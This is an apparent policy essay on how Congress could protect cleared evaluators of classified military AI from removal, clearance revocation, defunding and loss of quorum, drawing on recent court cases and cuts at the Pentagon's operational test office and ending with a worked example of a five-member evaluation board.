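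The office also cut its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after the list had grown from 237 in 2021. The net fall was 92, but the watchdog group POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts 99 programmes dropped, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle. The staff cuts may not explain the whole decline, since GAO mentions several factors behind the office's decisions.

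### The effect on testing, including AI

Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to know which tests they no longer have time to examine.

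The most useful finding for a cleared AI evaluator is that ending a support contract can cut off access to test data without anyone refusing a document. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, manages the Pentagon's raw test data under contract. When Hegseth stopped contractor support, the action officers lost access to the central data store for about two months, although they still had a legal right to every record they needed.

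The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for staff to oversee classified programmes. Losing such space would hinder evaluators of a classified AI system even more, because they would need a secure room to read about the system and suitable computers in that room to test it.

The Pentagon increasingly buys weapons through a faster process called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 of these projects, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Action officers feared that the armed services could use this process to avoid the tests the law requires. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require the office to oversee such projects and other programmes below the "major" threshold, including classified ones. Without that requirement,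 a classified AI project could escape the office's review if it was left off the office's oversight list.

There is less direct evidence about AI. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's former acquisition chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that testers with the right skills are "people you can't just grab off the street". He especially valued the expert contractors, and the magazine noted that the need for them would grow as weapons used more AI. DOT&E itself wrote in *T&E Resources* that the department must recruit, train and keep people with AI skills.

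In his introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Quade wrote that the office had "maintained its objectivity and independence" and was concentrating on its statutory duties. He called for better facilities to imitate enemy weapons that use AI, and for more attention to how troops cope with AI-heavy systems. These are sensible priorities, but the introduction does not explain how a much smaller staff would carry them out. The report is dated March 2026, after the legal deadline of January 31. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 may explain some of the delay.

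### Congress's objections and the missing reports

In October 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, warned Hegseth that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Two months later Congress responded in the annual defence act by requiring the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job, and to fund contracts with research centres like the Institute for Defense Analyses.

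The new law is a weak safeguard because it does not define "sufficient". The Secretary decides how much to request, and a Director who disagreed would have to argue with a superior. A minimum number of staff, which Congress could have set, would be easier to check. The same act has a separate part on AI, as Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes, but the section on the Director does not mention AI.

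On July 30, 2026, Amy Henninger, by then the office's Director, took 25 years of its unclassified annual reports off the public website. Readers now need a military identity card to see them, and getting one requires an FBI background check. The department told reporters that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American forces.

That worry is plausible for new reports, since individually harmless facts can reveal a weakness when combined, but it is a poor reason to remove old reports, which foreign governments have had up to 25 years to copy. The department also restricted whole reports rather than only the passages that worried it. At Henninger's nomination hearing in 2025, Warren had asked her to promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible. Henninger replied, "Yes, Senator. To the maximum extent possible."

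Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the department is legally required to publish the reports online. The section on the Director is narrower, requiring the Director to also send Congress a version without distribution restrictions if the report to Congress is restricted. Members could presumably publish that version, so public access would then depend on whether any did.

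### Losing a clearance

A president who wants to stop an inspector general or a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can dismiss them. Withdrawing the clearances of career testers and contractors may be easier than dismissing them. They would keep their jobs, at least at first, but could no longer enter classified facilities or open classified files.

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Navy submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such appeals from federal employees. The Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether Egan deserved a clearance. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting whether someone might reveal secrets,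 a judgment outsiders are badly placed to second-guess.

Under *Egan*, the Pentagon can therefore get around a for-cause protection while the protection remains law. Suppose Congress allowed the Pentagon to dismiss an AI evaluator only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Pentagon could still withdraw the evaluator's clearance, leaving the evaluator unable to do useful work. It might even argue that it may dismiss the evaluator for failing to do a job the evaluator can no longer legally do. A court could review the dismissal but would be reluctant to examine the clearance decision behind it.

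Some rulings since 2025 have limited this power when the government revokes clearances as punishment. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of 15 named people, including Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In December Judge Amir Ali, of the federal district court in Washington, blocked the order as it applied to Zaid. Ali found that the government was probably punishing Zaid for his clients and had not individually assessed whether he was a security risk. Earlier that year, other judges on the same court had ruled for law firms that Trump had targeted.

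These rulings offer an evaluator some protection, but an agency could get around them. Ali left the government free to revoke Zaid's clearance through its normal process for unrelated reasons. An agency that disliked an evaluator's findings could open a routine security review without mentioning those findings. The evaluator would then have to prove a hidden motive, probably using classified evidence. The government could also cite *Lee v. Garland* (2024), in which the D.C. Circuit refused to consider an FBI employee's claims that the bureau had revoked his clearance unconstitutionally.

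### Dismissing the staff

Most of the people who would test a classified AI system are employees, and the removal cases about presidential appointees do not directly cover them. An office could lose its whole testing team even if its head stayed in the job.

In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, issued the best recent ruling for such staff. After Trump ordered an end to diversity programmes in January 2025, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence moved to dismiss nineteen career officers who had been working on them temporarily. Neither agency accused any of the officers of misconduct or poor work. The officers accepted that the agencies' directors could dismiss them, but asked for an internal appeal and help finding another post, both of which were steps in the CIA's own rules.

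The appeals court agreed by two votes to one. In *John Doe 1 v. Office of the Director of National Intelligence*, Berner (2026) wrote for the majority that rules can create a legal entitlement when they specify what an agency must do. Under the CIA's rules, staff "will" meet an employee in a surplus post and try to place them elsewhere. So although the officers had no right to their jobs, they had a right to this procedure, which the government could not take away without due process. The court could hear the case because *Webster v. Doe*, another 1988 Supreme Court decision, allows judges to consider constitutional claims against CIA dismissals.

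The agencies argued that an appeal would be pointless because it would go to the director who had ordered the dismissal. Berner answered that the director might change his mind. This conflicts with Judge Reyes's reasoning in the inspectors general's case, but that case concerned notice to Congress, while the CIA's rules promised a procedure to the employees themselves. A law that gave a cleared AI evaluator a personal right to a hearing might therefore be easier to enforce than one that only required the President to notify Congress.

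Judge Paul Niemeyer dissented, pointing to another passage in the CIA's rules, which lets the director dismiss anyone "at any time without regard to any procedural steps". He thought that the two procedures bound only junior officials and that the majority had intruded on national security decisions. His reading of that passage is the more natural one. The majority relied on the rules as a whole, and on the fact that the agencies gave no reason for the dismissals except Trump's order. In August 2026 the agencies asked for a rehearing (Mealey's, *Intel Agencies Want 4th Circuit To Rehear Split Panel's DEIA Worker Firing*, 2026).

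Even if the ruling survives, it leaves a gap for cleared staff. The CIA's rules deny the internal appeal to anyone "terminated because of revocation of access to classified information". An agency could revoke an employee's access and then dismiss them for lacking it. *Egan* would make the revocation hard to challenge, and the rules would allow no internal appeal against the dismissal.

Civil servants elsewhere, including most of the Pentagon's civilian testers, have stronger statutory protections. Those protections could be weakened by a case in the Federal Circuit, which reviews decisions of the Merit Systems Protection Board. The case concerns two immigration judges whom the Trump administration dismissed, citing the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution. Wagner (2026), in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*, reported in June that all the court's judges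 would hear the case together, a step they reserve for their most important disputes. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August that the hearing was due that fall and that the case could significantly affect federal workers.

Whether weapons testers stay protected would depend on the court's reasoning. Immigration judges decide whether people may stay in the country, so the government can argue that they are officers who use the President's power. A tester who measures how often an AI system misidentifies a vehicle doesn't make that kind of decision. A ruling limited to officials with real legal authority would probably leave that tester protected, but a broader ruling might not.

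### The outside auditor in the White House accord

In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for companies to use an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The auditor could become another check on companies that sell AI to the military. But because the accord is voluntary, it cannot give the auditor protected tenure, a public budget or the right to see classified systems.

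A contract could add some terms the accord lacks, such as a fixed term and fees paid in advance. But if the company chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would depend on the business it was reviewing. The Pentagon would still control access to its networks, so an auditor could approve the company's internal controls without seeing how the armed forces had changed the company's model or what they used it for.

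## Ways to protect a cleared AI evaluator, and what each withstands

An administration can disable an overseer by removing its officials, cutting off its access, cutting its funding or leaving it without a quorum. Congress has at least nine ways to protect a cleared AI evaluator, but none blocks all four routes. *Trump v. Slaughter* cast the most doubt on the most familiar protection, a limit on the President's grounds for dismissing an official.

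| Design | What it protects against | Standing after *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause clause | Removal | Doubtful for the head of an agency, better for an inferior officer |
| Purely advisory remit | Nothing directly, but it helps a for-cause clause survive | Left open |
| Home in the legislative branch | Removal by the President, and White House control of money | Safe if the evaluator only reports |
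| Experts appointed by a court | Removal, in most cases | Left open |
| Contractor or research centre | Removal of individual experts | Not affected |
| Named successors and staff powers | Loss of a quorum, and some effects of removal | Probably safe |
| Multi-year money outside White House control | Loss of money | Probably safe |
| Reports to Congress by a fixed date | Suppression of findings | Probably safe, though presidents object to some versions |
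| Fielding that depends on an evaluation | Makes all four routes more costly | Probably safe if the evaluator has no veto |

### A for-cause clause and an advisory remit

Congress could specify that the President may dismiss the evaluator only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. That would supply the explicit language the D.C. Circuit did not find in the privacy board's statute. But after *Slaughter*, the clause would probably be unconstitutional if the evaluator could make rules, decide cases or sue companies.

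Congress can improve the odds by not giving the evaluator those powers. The Supreme Court wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate "against private parties". Even a power to subpoena a contractor's training data might therefore weaken the evaluator's claim to be only an adviser. The Pentagon's contracts could instead require companies to hand over the data.

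Protecting advisers has some judicial support. In December 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld Trump's removal of members of two other boards, and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that "maybe" *Humphrey's Executor* still covered "agencies with purely advisory functions", such as the Commission on Civil Rights, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*. But five months earlier, Katsas had been on the panel that suspended the privacy board members' reinstatement, so he evidently did not think an advisory role alone was enough. His remark also came before *Slaughter*. Even if a purely advisory evaluator were protected, the Pentagon could ignore its advice.

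Another option is to make the evaluator an inferior officer under the Defense Secretary and rely on *Morrison v. Olson*, which upheld limits on removing an inferior officer. That exception to the president's removal power may not last, and the evaluator would have to work for the person responsible for the systems under test.

Congress has tried a different kind of protection at Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Its director can be removed only if a majority of an advisory board approves. Trump dismissed most of that board in January 2025, which left nobody able to approve a removal. Judge Royce Lamberth permanently blocked the administration from removing the director, Michael Abramowitz, and appeals judges sounded sceptical of the government's case, according to Law & Crime's *Judges seem skeptical of Kari Lake's pitch for ousting VOA head*. The government calls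 the restriction unconstitutional, and it can point to *Myers*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let the Senate veto a removal.

### A home in the legislative branch

Congress could put the evaluator in the legislative branch, as it did with GAO. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can be removed only by impeachment or by a joint resolution that cites one of a few causes listed in law. A joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, so neither Congress nor the President can easily act alone.

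An AI evaluator at GAO could test a system and report on it, but could not make decisions on the executive's behalf, such as forbidding the Pentagon to use the system. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out the law. It therefore struck down an arrangement in a 1985 deficit law under which the Comptroller General worked out automatic spending cuts and the President had to order them. The listed causes for removal may not protect the evaluator from Congress, because the Court thought that words such as "inefficiency" were broad enough to cover many disagreements with legislators.

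GAO's recent history also shows how much depends on who is appointed to lead it. Gene Dodaro, the last permanent head, retired at the end of 2025. Lawrence (2026), in *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield*, called the end of his term an opportunity for Congress "to reassert itself, or retreat further". In November 2026 the White House nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy to White House budget director Russell Vought, to lead GAO (FedScoop, *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*). GAO had found in a dozen reports that Vought's office broke the law on withholding money.

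By law, a ten-member commission sends the President at least three names, according to Dodaro and his predecessor David Walker, whose op-ed is quoted in FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'*. The search that led to Dodaro's appointment took a year and included interviews with 13 applicants. In *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (Heckman, 2026), a Senate aide says Ueland's nomination bypassed this process. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure it had followed the spirit.

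Ueland promised not to be a "lackey", and the Senate may still reject him. If it confirms him, though, the 15-year term will protect a White House ally long after Trump leaves office. Bobby Kogan, a budget expert at the liberal Center for American Progress, pointed out that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they held the presidency and both houses of Congress, according to Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly*. Removing him would fix that problem, but it would also show that a new majority can replace the Comptroller General.

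A legislative-branch label can also fail to protect an office that does executive work. The dispute over the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, is the current test. Her office belongs to the Library of Congress and advises Congress on copyright. In May 2025 it released a report on AI that reportedly displeased the administration. Trump, who had just dismissed the Librarian of Congress, named Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, as acting librarian and moved to dismiss Perlmutter too.

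The D.C. Circuit let Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, keep working while she sued over her firing. Judge Florence Pan wrote that removing Congress's adviser over her advice was "akin to the President trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk" (Roll Call, *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter*, 2025). The Supreme Court left the D.C. Circuit's order in place on June 30, 2026, the day after *Slaughter* (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026).

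Perlmutter has not won yet. According to SCOTUSblog, the government argues that the Library is part of the executive branch and that a court could award her only back pay. Her office registers copyrights and writes regulations as well as advising, which helps the government's argument. In October 2026 the administration again asked the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her (Lidgett 2026, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

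An AI evaluator in the legislative branch would be safer from removal with no regulatory duties and with a superior whom the President cannot replace. Neither precaution would get the evaluator into a classified test site, because the Pentagon would still control access.

### Experts chosen by a court or hired under contract

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews secret surveillance, can call on outside experts. Since 2015 the law has required the presiding judges of that court and its review court to keep a list of at least five such experts. The judges choose them, so the President cannot drop an expert whose arguments he dislikes. But the executive branch still decides whether the experts get clearances.

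Congress could ask judges to appoint AI evaluators in the same way. The Constitution lets courts appoint inferior officers, and in *Morrison* the Supreme Court upheld the appointment of a prosecutor by judges. But it also warned that such appointments must not be incongruous with a court's ordinary work, and picking people to test weapons might be. The surveillance court's experts help judges decide pending cases, but no judge approves the fielding of a drone. This approach would work better for an AI system that searches intercepted messages, because the surveillance court already reviews the rules for such searches and could ask an expert how often the system breaks them.

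A researcher who only gives advice under contract is not a federal officer, so removal cases such as *Slaughter* don't apply. The Pentagon already relies on federally funded research centres, nonprofits that get unusual access to government data and must avoid conflicts of interest. Their agreements can last up to five years before a review. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from some kinds of retaliation for what they say.

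A client can end a contract faster than a president can replace a Senate-confirmed official. Hegseth gave the operational test office seven days to end its contractor support. Congress could reduce this risk by having GAO hold the researchers' contract and pay them. The Pentagon then couldn't cancel the contract, but it could still refuse to admit the researchers.

### Why a quorum rule can silence an overseer

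The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress respond to *Slaughter* with quorum and supermajority rules. If a commission needs a minimum number of members to act, the Senate can block it by refusing to confirm the President's nominees. If it needs four votes out of five and no party may hold more than three seats, the President's party cannot act alone. The service warns that such rules could slow an agency or leave it unable to act.

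For a regulator, that risk is partly intended, because it helps protect the public from the regulator. A president usually wants a regulator to act, for example by repealing rules or bringing cases, and a quorum rule forces him to bargain with the other party first. An overseer mostly criticises the President's own administration. If it stops working, the programmes it reviews carry on and he loses very little, so a quorum rule can protect the government from scrutiny.

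A law creating an AI evaluation board should let any one member open a test or publish a finding, but require three votes to stop a test or withhold a report, even when some of the five seats are vacant. This reverses the usual thresholds. A single careless or partisan member could then embarrass the board, but requiring each report to list its supporters and letting other members publish their objections alongside it would limit the damage.

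Congress should also write the staff's powers into the statute, because boards have struggled to pass on their powers when members leave. At the end of 2007, the National Labor Relations Board gave its powers to three members, one of whom soon left. The other two decided almost 600 cases before the Supreme Court ruled in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) that they had lacked the authority. The privacy board's policy for operating without a quorum avoids that problem by not letting anyone act for the board, but it gives one remaining member control over whether staff can publish.

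A better statute would name a career official to take over the testing programme when the board loses its quorum. That official could start new tests, finish old ones and send results to Congress without any member's approval. The President could then no longer close the whole office by removing a few people at the top, though he could still remove members and might dismiss the official too.

### Money and clearances

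Multi-year funding helps only if the White House cannot withhold it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) closed the inspectors general's council through apportionment, its power to control when agencies can spend their appropriations, even though the council's fund had no expiry date. Congress could exempt an AI evaluator from OMB's control, as it already does for the International Trade Commission, which investigates unfair imports and schedules the release of its own appropriation.

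Independent funding does not protect an office if the person in charge declines the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 Vought, who was by then both OMB director and the bureau's acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. He also halted much of its work and moved to lay off staff, and the employees' union sued.

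The full D.C. Circuit heard the union's case in February 2026. The government argued that agency leaders could stop work and cut staff as long as Congress had not prescribed staffing levels or how to spend the money, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument*. If Congress set a minimum number of testers and a minimum sum for testing, the evaluator would be harder to dismantle even under the government's argument, but the office might have to keep people it no longer needed after the technology changed.

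Clearances are harder to protect because courts defer to the executive branch under *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. The case of Mark Zaid, a lawyer whose clearance was revoked, may show how far that deference goes. The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeal in May 2026. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* describes the argument, much of which was about whether courts could review the revocation. Zaid's lawyer stressed that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal.

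A statute could guarantee an evaluator all of these. A judge could then check whether the Pentagon had followed the steps without deciding whether the evaluator was trustworthy. The Pentagon would reasonably object that it must be able to cut off a suspected spy at once. Congress could allow an immediate suspension but require the department to finish its review within, say, 60 days. It could also require the department to clear a replacement in the meantime, so that testing would continue even if the evaluator lost the clearance.

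### Reports to Congress by a fixed date

If the law sets a fixed reporting date, officials who might prefer silence don't get to decide whether to publish. The evaluator also doesn't have to choose to confront the Defense Secretary, because everyone already knows when the report is due.

The executive branch has long objected to reports that reach Congress without its review. In 1982 the Justice Department advised that Congress could not require an executive agency to send it reports directly without the President's prior approval. A statute can partly meet this objection by requiring that the report go to the Secretary and Congress on the same day, and by giving the Secretary 30 days to add comments but no power to change the text. An administration that took the 1982 advice literally would still object.

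Missed deadlines are a bigger practical problem. The operational test office's latest annual report was weeks late. Members of Congress could complain about such a delay but would have trouble getting a court to order a report.

Congress could instead require the evaluator to automatically send a copy of the raw results, the test plan and the system's version number each week to secure storage run by the armed services committees. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, although their staff do. If the evaluator then lost an account, a badge or a job, the committees would still have the evidence, and the Pentagon could not delete it. Raw data is easy to misread, and a second copy of a weapon's faults gives foreign spies a second target. These risks are a good reason to limit the storage to a few sites and systems.

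### No fielding without an evaluation

A deadline would mean more if the Pentagon could not go ahead without the report. Federal law already works this way for major weapons. The Pentagon first buys a small number, in a stage called low-rate initial production, and tests them under realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation then reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon may not make the final decision to move to full-rate production until the Secretary and the congressional defence committees have the report.

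The Secretary can buy a weapon even if the Director reports that it failed, so the Director has no veto that a court might treat as executive power. Congress has broad power to decide which weapons to fund and on what terms, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies. A president's constitutional objection would be strongest in wartime, when commanders wanted to use a weapon that already existed.

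The existing law leaves several ways around the report:

- The Pentagon can put a weapon into use before the full-rate decision, and the Director then has to report only as soon as practicable.
- It can keep buying at the lower rate. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 F-35 fighters before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.
- Programmes outside the "major" category can escape the rule entirely.

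Formal waivers are narrower. The Director can waive the ban on advisers who helped develop the weapon if satisfied that they will be impartial. A related law on live-fire tests, in which testers attack a complete, combat-ready system, lets the Secretary waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

The production rule fits AI badly because it uses the full-rate production decision as the point to stop and check. That works for fighters, which take money and years to build in quantity, but the Pentagon could copy an AI model at almost no cost and send it to every unit in an afternoon. The Pentagon also treats most software bought through its special software process as outside the major programmes. A rule for AI would have to apply to operational use rather than production, and to each significant new version, since an update can change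 how a system behaves.

Such a rule would give an administration a reason to keep an oversight office staffed, as it had at the labour board. At present, a president who empties an oversight office gets less criticism and keeps his programmes. If fielding depended on an evaluation, emptying the office would hold up the programmes too.

The evaluator could abuse this rule by never finishing its report. Congress could let the Pentagon proceed if no report arrived within 90 days, but stop the clock whenever the department had withheld records, clearances or staff. The two sides would then argue about who had caused a delay. It would also be sensible to let the Secretary waive the rule for one named system in an emergency, in writing and for no more than 180 days. Routine waivers could defeat the rule, but the Secretary would be on record as responsible for each one.

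A president could also get around the rule by installing a friendly evaluator who approves everything quickly, since an obliging report would satisfy the statute just as well as an honest one. The rule therefore protects the office better than it protects the quality of its work, and it needs the automatic transfer of raw results as a check. Placing the evaluator in the legislative branch would also make the rule harder to defend. If GAO could hold up a weapon by withholding a report, the government would probably argue, citing *Bowsher*, that Congress was controlling military operations through its own officer.

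### The case for an evaluator who answers to the President

Many lawyers and officials would say that most of these designs solve the wrong problem, because decisions about how the armed forces fight belong to people whom voters can remove. If a cautious evaluator delays a system that would have shot down incoming missiles, and soldiers die, the public should know who is responsible. The Supreme Court makes this point generally in *Slaughter*, where it writes of knowing "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Voters can fire a president but not an evaluator with a fixed term.

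Protection from the President may also shift an official's loyalty to Congress. The opinion cites Elena Kagan, who wrote as a law professor in 2001 that insulating officials from the President tends to increase Congress's authority over them. Congressional committees control budgets and hearings, and some of their members represent districts where contractors build the weapons. An evaluator who depended on a committee might be too lenient with a system made in the chairman's state.

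Protection from removal also doesn't guarantee expertise. In his concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch describes William Humphrey, the commissioner in *Humphrey's Executor*, as a failed Senate candidate with close ties to lumber companies that the commission had investigated. A president could fill a protected AI board with loyalists or former contractors, and the next president would have to keep them.

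The practical argument against insulating an evaluator may be stronger than the constitutional one. President Grant asked, in a line the Court quotes from *Myers*, "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?" A programme manager with a half-built AI system will show its faults more readily to a colleague the Secretary trusts than to an outsider who must tell Congress everything. Early access is valuable because faults are cheapest to fix early. An insulated evaluator might not see the system until it is finished, and the Pentagon might then not want to use even an excellent report.

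The evidence on access is mixed, even for officials Trump kept in office. Intelligence agencies cooperated with the privacy board's staff under Beth Williams, but the Department of Homeland Security repeatedly refused information to its inspector general, Joseph Cuffari.

Accountability to voters is a strong argument against giving an evaluator a veto, but a much weaker one against letting Congress see test results, because voters cannot blame a president for faults that nobody reports. A reasonable compromise would have two evaluators. An adviser whom the President could dismiss at will would work with developers from the start, and a separate office would check the finished system and report to Congress. The Pentagon would pay for some tests twice, and its engineers would object to the duplication, probably with good reason.

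### What Congress has proposed

Few bills from 2025 and 2026 deal with an evaluator's tenure. The annual defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models, led by the chief AI office, whose head the Defense Secretary can replace. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a programme at the Energy Department to test advanced AI before companies deploy it. Their bill would put pressure on developers but would not give the testers protected terms.

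The most relevant bill would change how certain legislative-branch officers are appointed and removed, though it is not about AI. The House passed the bill, H.R. 6028, the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, in 2026. It would move the Library of Congress and the Government Publishing Office towards the system used for the Architect of the Capitol, who manages the Capitol buildings and whom Congress now appoints and removes itself. The bill leaves out the Comptroller General, according to First Branch Forecast's *Big Changes for the Library of Congress and Government Publishing Office*.

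The bill may also weaken an existing protection. *Copyright Chief Firing Fight Paused Over Pending Legislation* (Moreno, 2026) reports that a judge paused Perlmutter's lawsuit in September 2026 because pending legislation would let the President appoint the head of the Copyright Office. That legislation is probably H.R. 6028, which *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (Reid) connects with her case. The bill might therefore let the President appoint one of the Library's main advisers, even as it gives Congress control over the Library's head.

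H.R. 6517, introduced in December 2025, would change how the Comptroller General is appointed, according to the caption in LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB6517* (2025). After Ueland's nomination, the appointment process looks like the part most in need of repair.

### A worked example: a five-member evaluation board

Suppose Congress creates a five-member board to evaluate classified military AI, with no more than three members from one party and a budget of $24 million a year. Its staff are testing a system that picks targets for drones. The contractor says the system mistakes a civilian truck for a military one in 2 cases out of 100, but the staff find that it does so in 8 out of 100 in dusty conditions. Their report is due on June 1, and the Pentagon wants to field the system that month.

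The weak statute gives board members six-year terms but does not mention removal. The board needs four members for a quorum, a rule Congress intended to guarantee that both parties would take part. OMB apportions the board's money, its staff have ordinary clearances, and the Pentagon can act without its report.

The strong statute explicitly allows members to be removed only for cause. It also lets any member publish, designates a career official to run the tests if the board loses its quorum, and requires copies of the results to go to Congress every week. The board gets $48 million for two years, and OMB does not apportion the money. The Pentagon cannot field the system until the report reaches Congress, unless the Secretary signs a 180-day waiver.

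In March the President dismisses the two members from the other party. Under the weak statute, this leaves the board one member short of a quorum, so it cannot adopt the report. Congress wrote the quorum rule to protect the minority, but here it makes removing the minority more effective. With a quorum of three, the remaining members could still act, but they might vote to soften the findings.

Under the strong statute, the two members can sue under the for-cause clause. They may well lose, and even if they win, a court might take more than a year or decline to reinstate them, so the clause does little to protect the June report. The report can still come out because the staff can finish it without a vote, and withholding it takes three votes, so all three remaining members would have to agree.

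In April the Pentagon suspends the staff's clearances, citing a security review. Work stops under both statutes because no court is likely to restore the clearances in time. Under the weak statute, the only record of the dust tests is on a network the staff can no longer access. Under the strong statute, the committees already have the results through the previous week, and the Pentagon's 90-day clock stops until it clears the staff or their replacements.

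In May OMB refuses to release any more money. The weak board has funds only until the end of the month, so it sends its staff home on June 1. The strong board has spent $16 million in the first eight months of the fiscal year and has $32 million left, enough for another 16 months. OMB has no power to withhold that money. But if the President can persuade Congress not to renew it, he can wait for it to run out.

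By mid-June, the weak board has published nothing, and the drones go into service with the contractor's figure of 2 in 100. Under the strong statute, the President can still send them into service, but the Defense Secretary must first sign a waiver saying that the evaluation is unfinished and send it to committees that already have the figure of 8 in 100.
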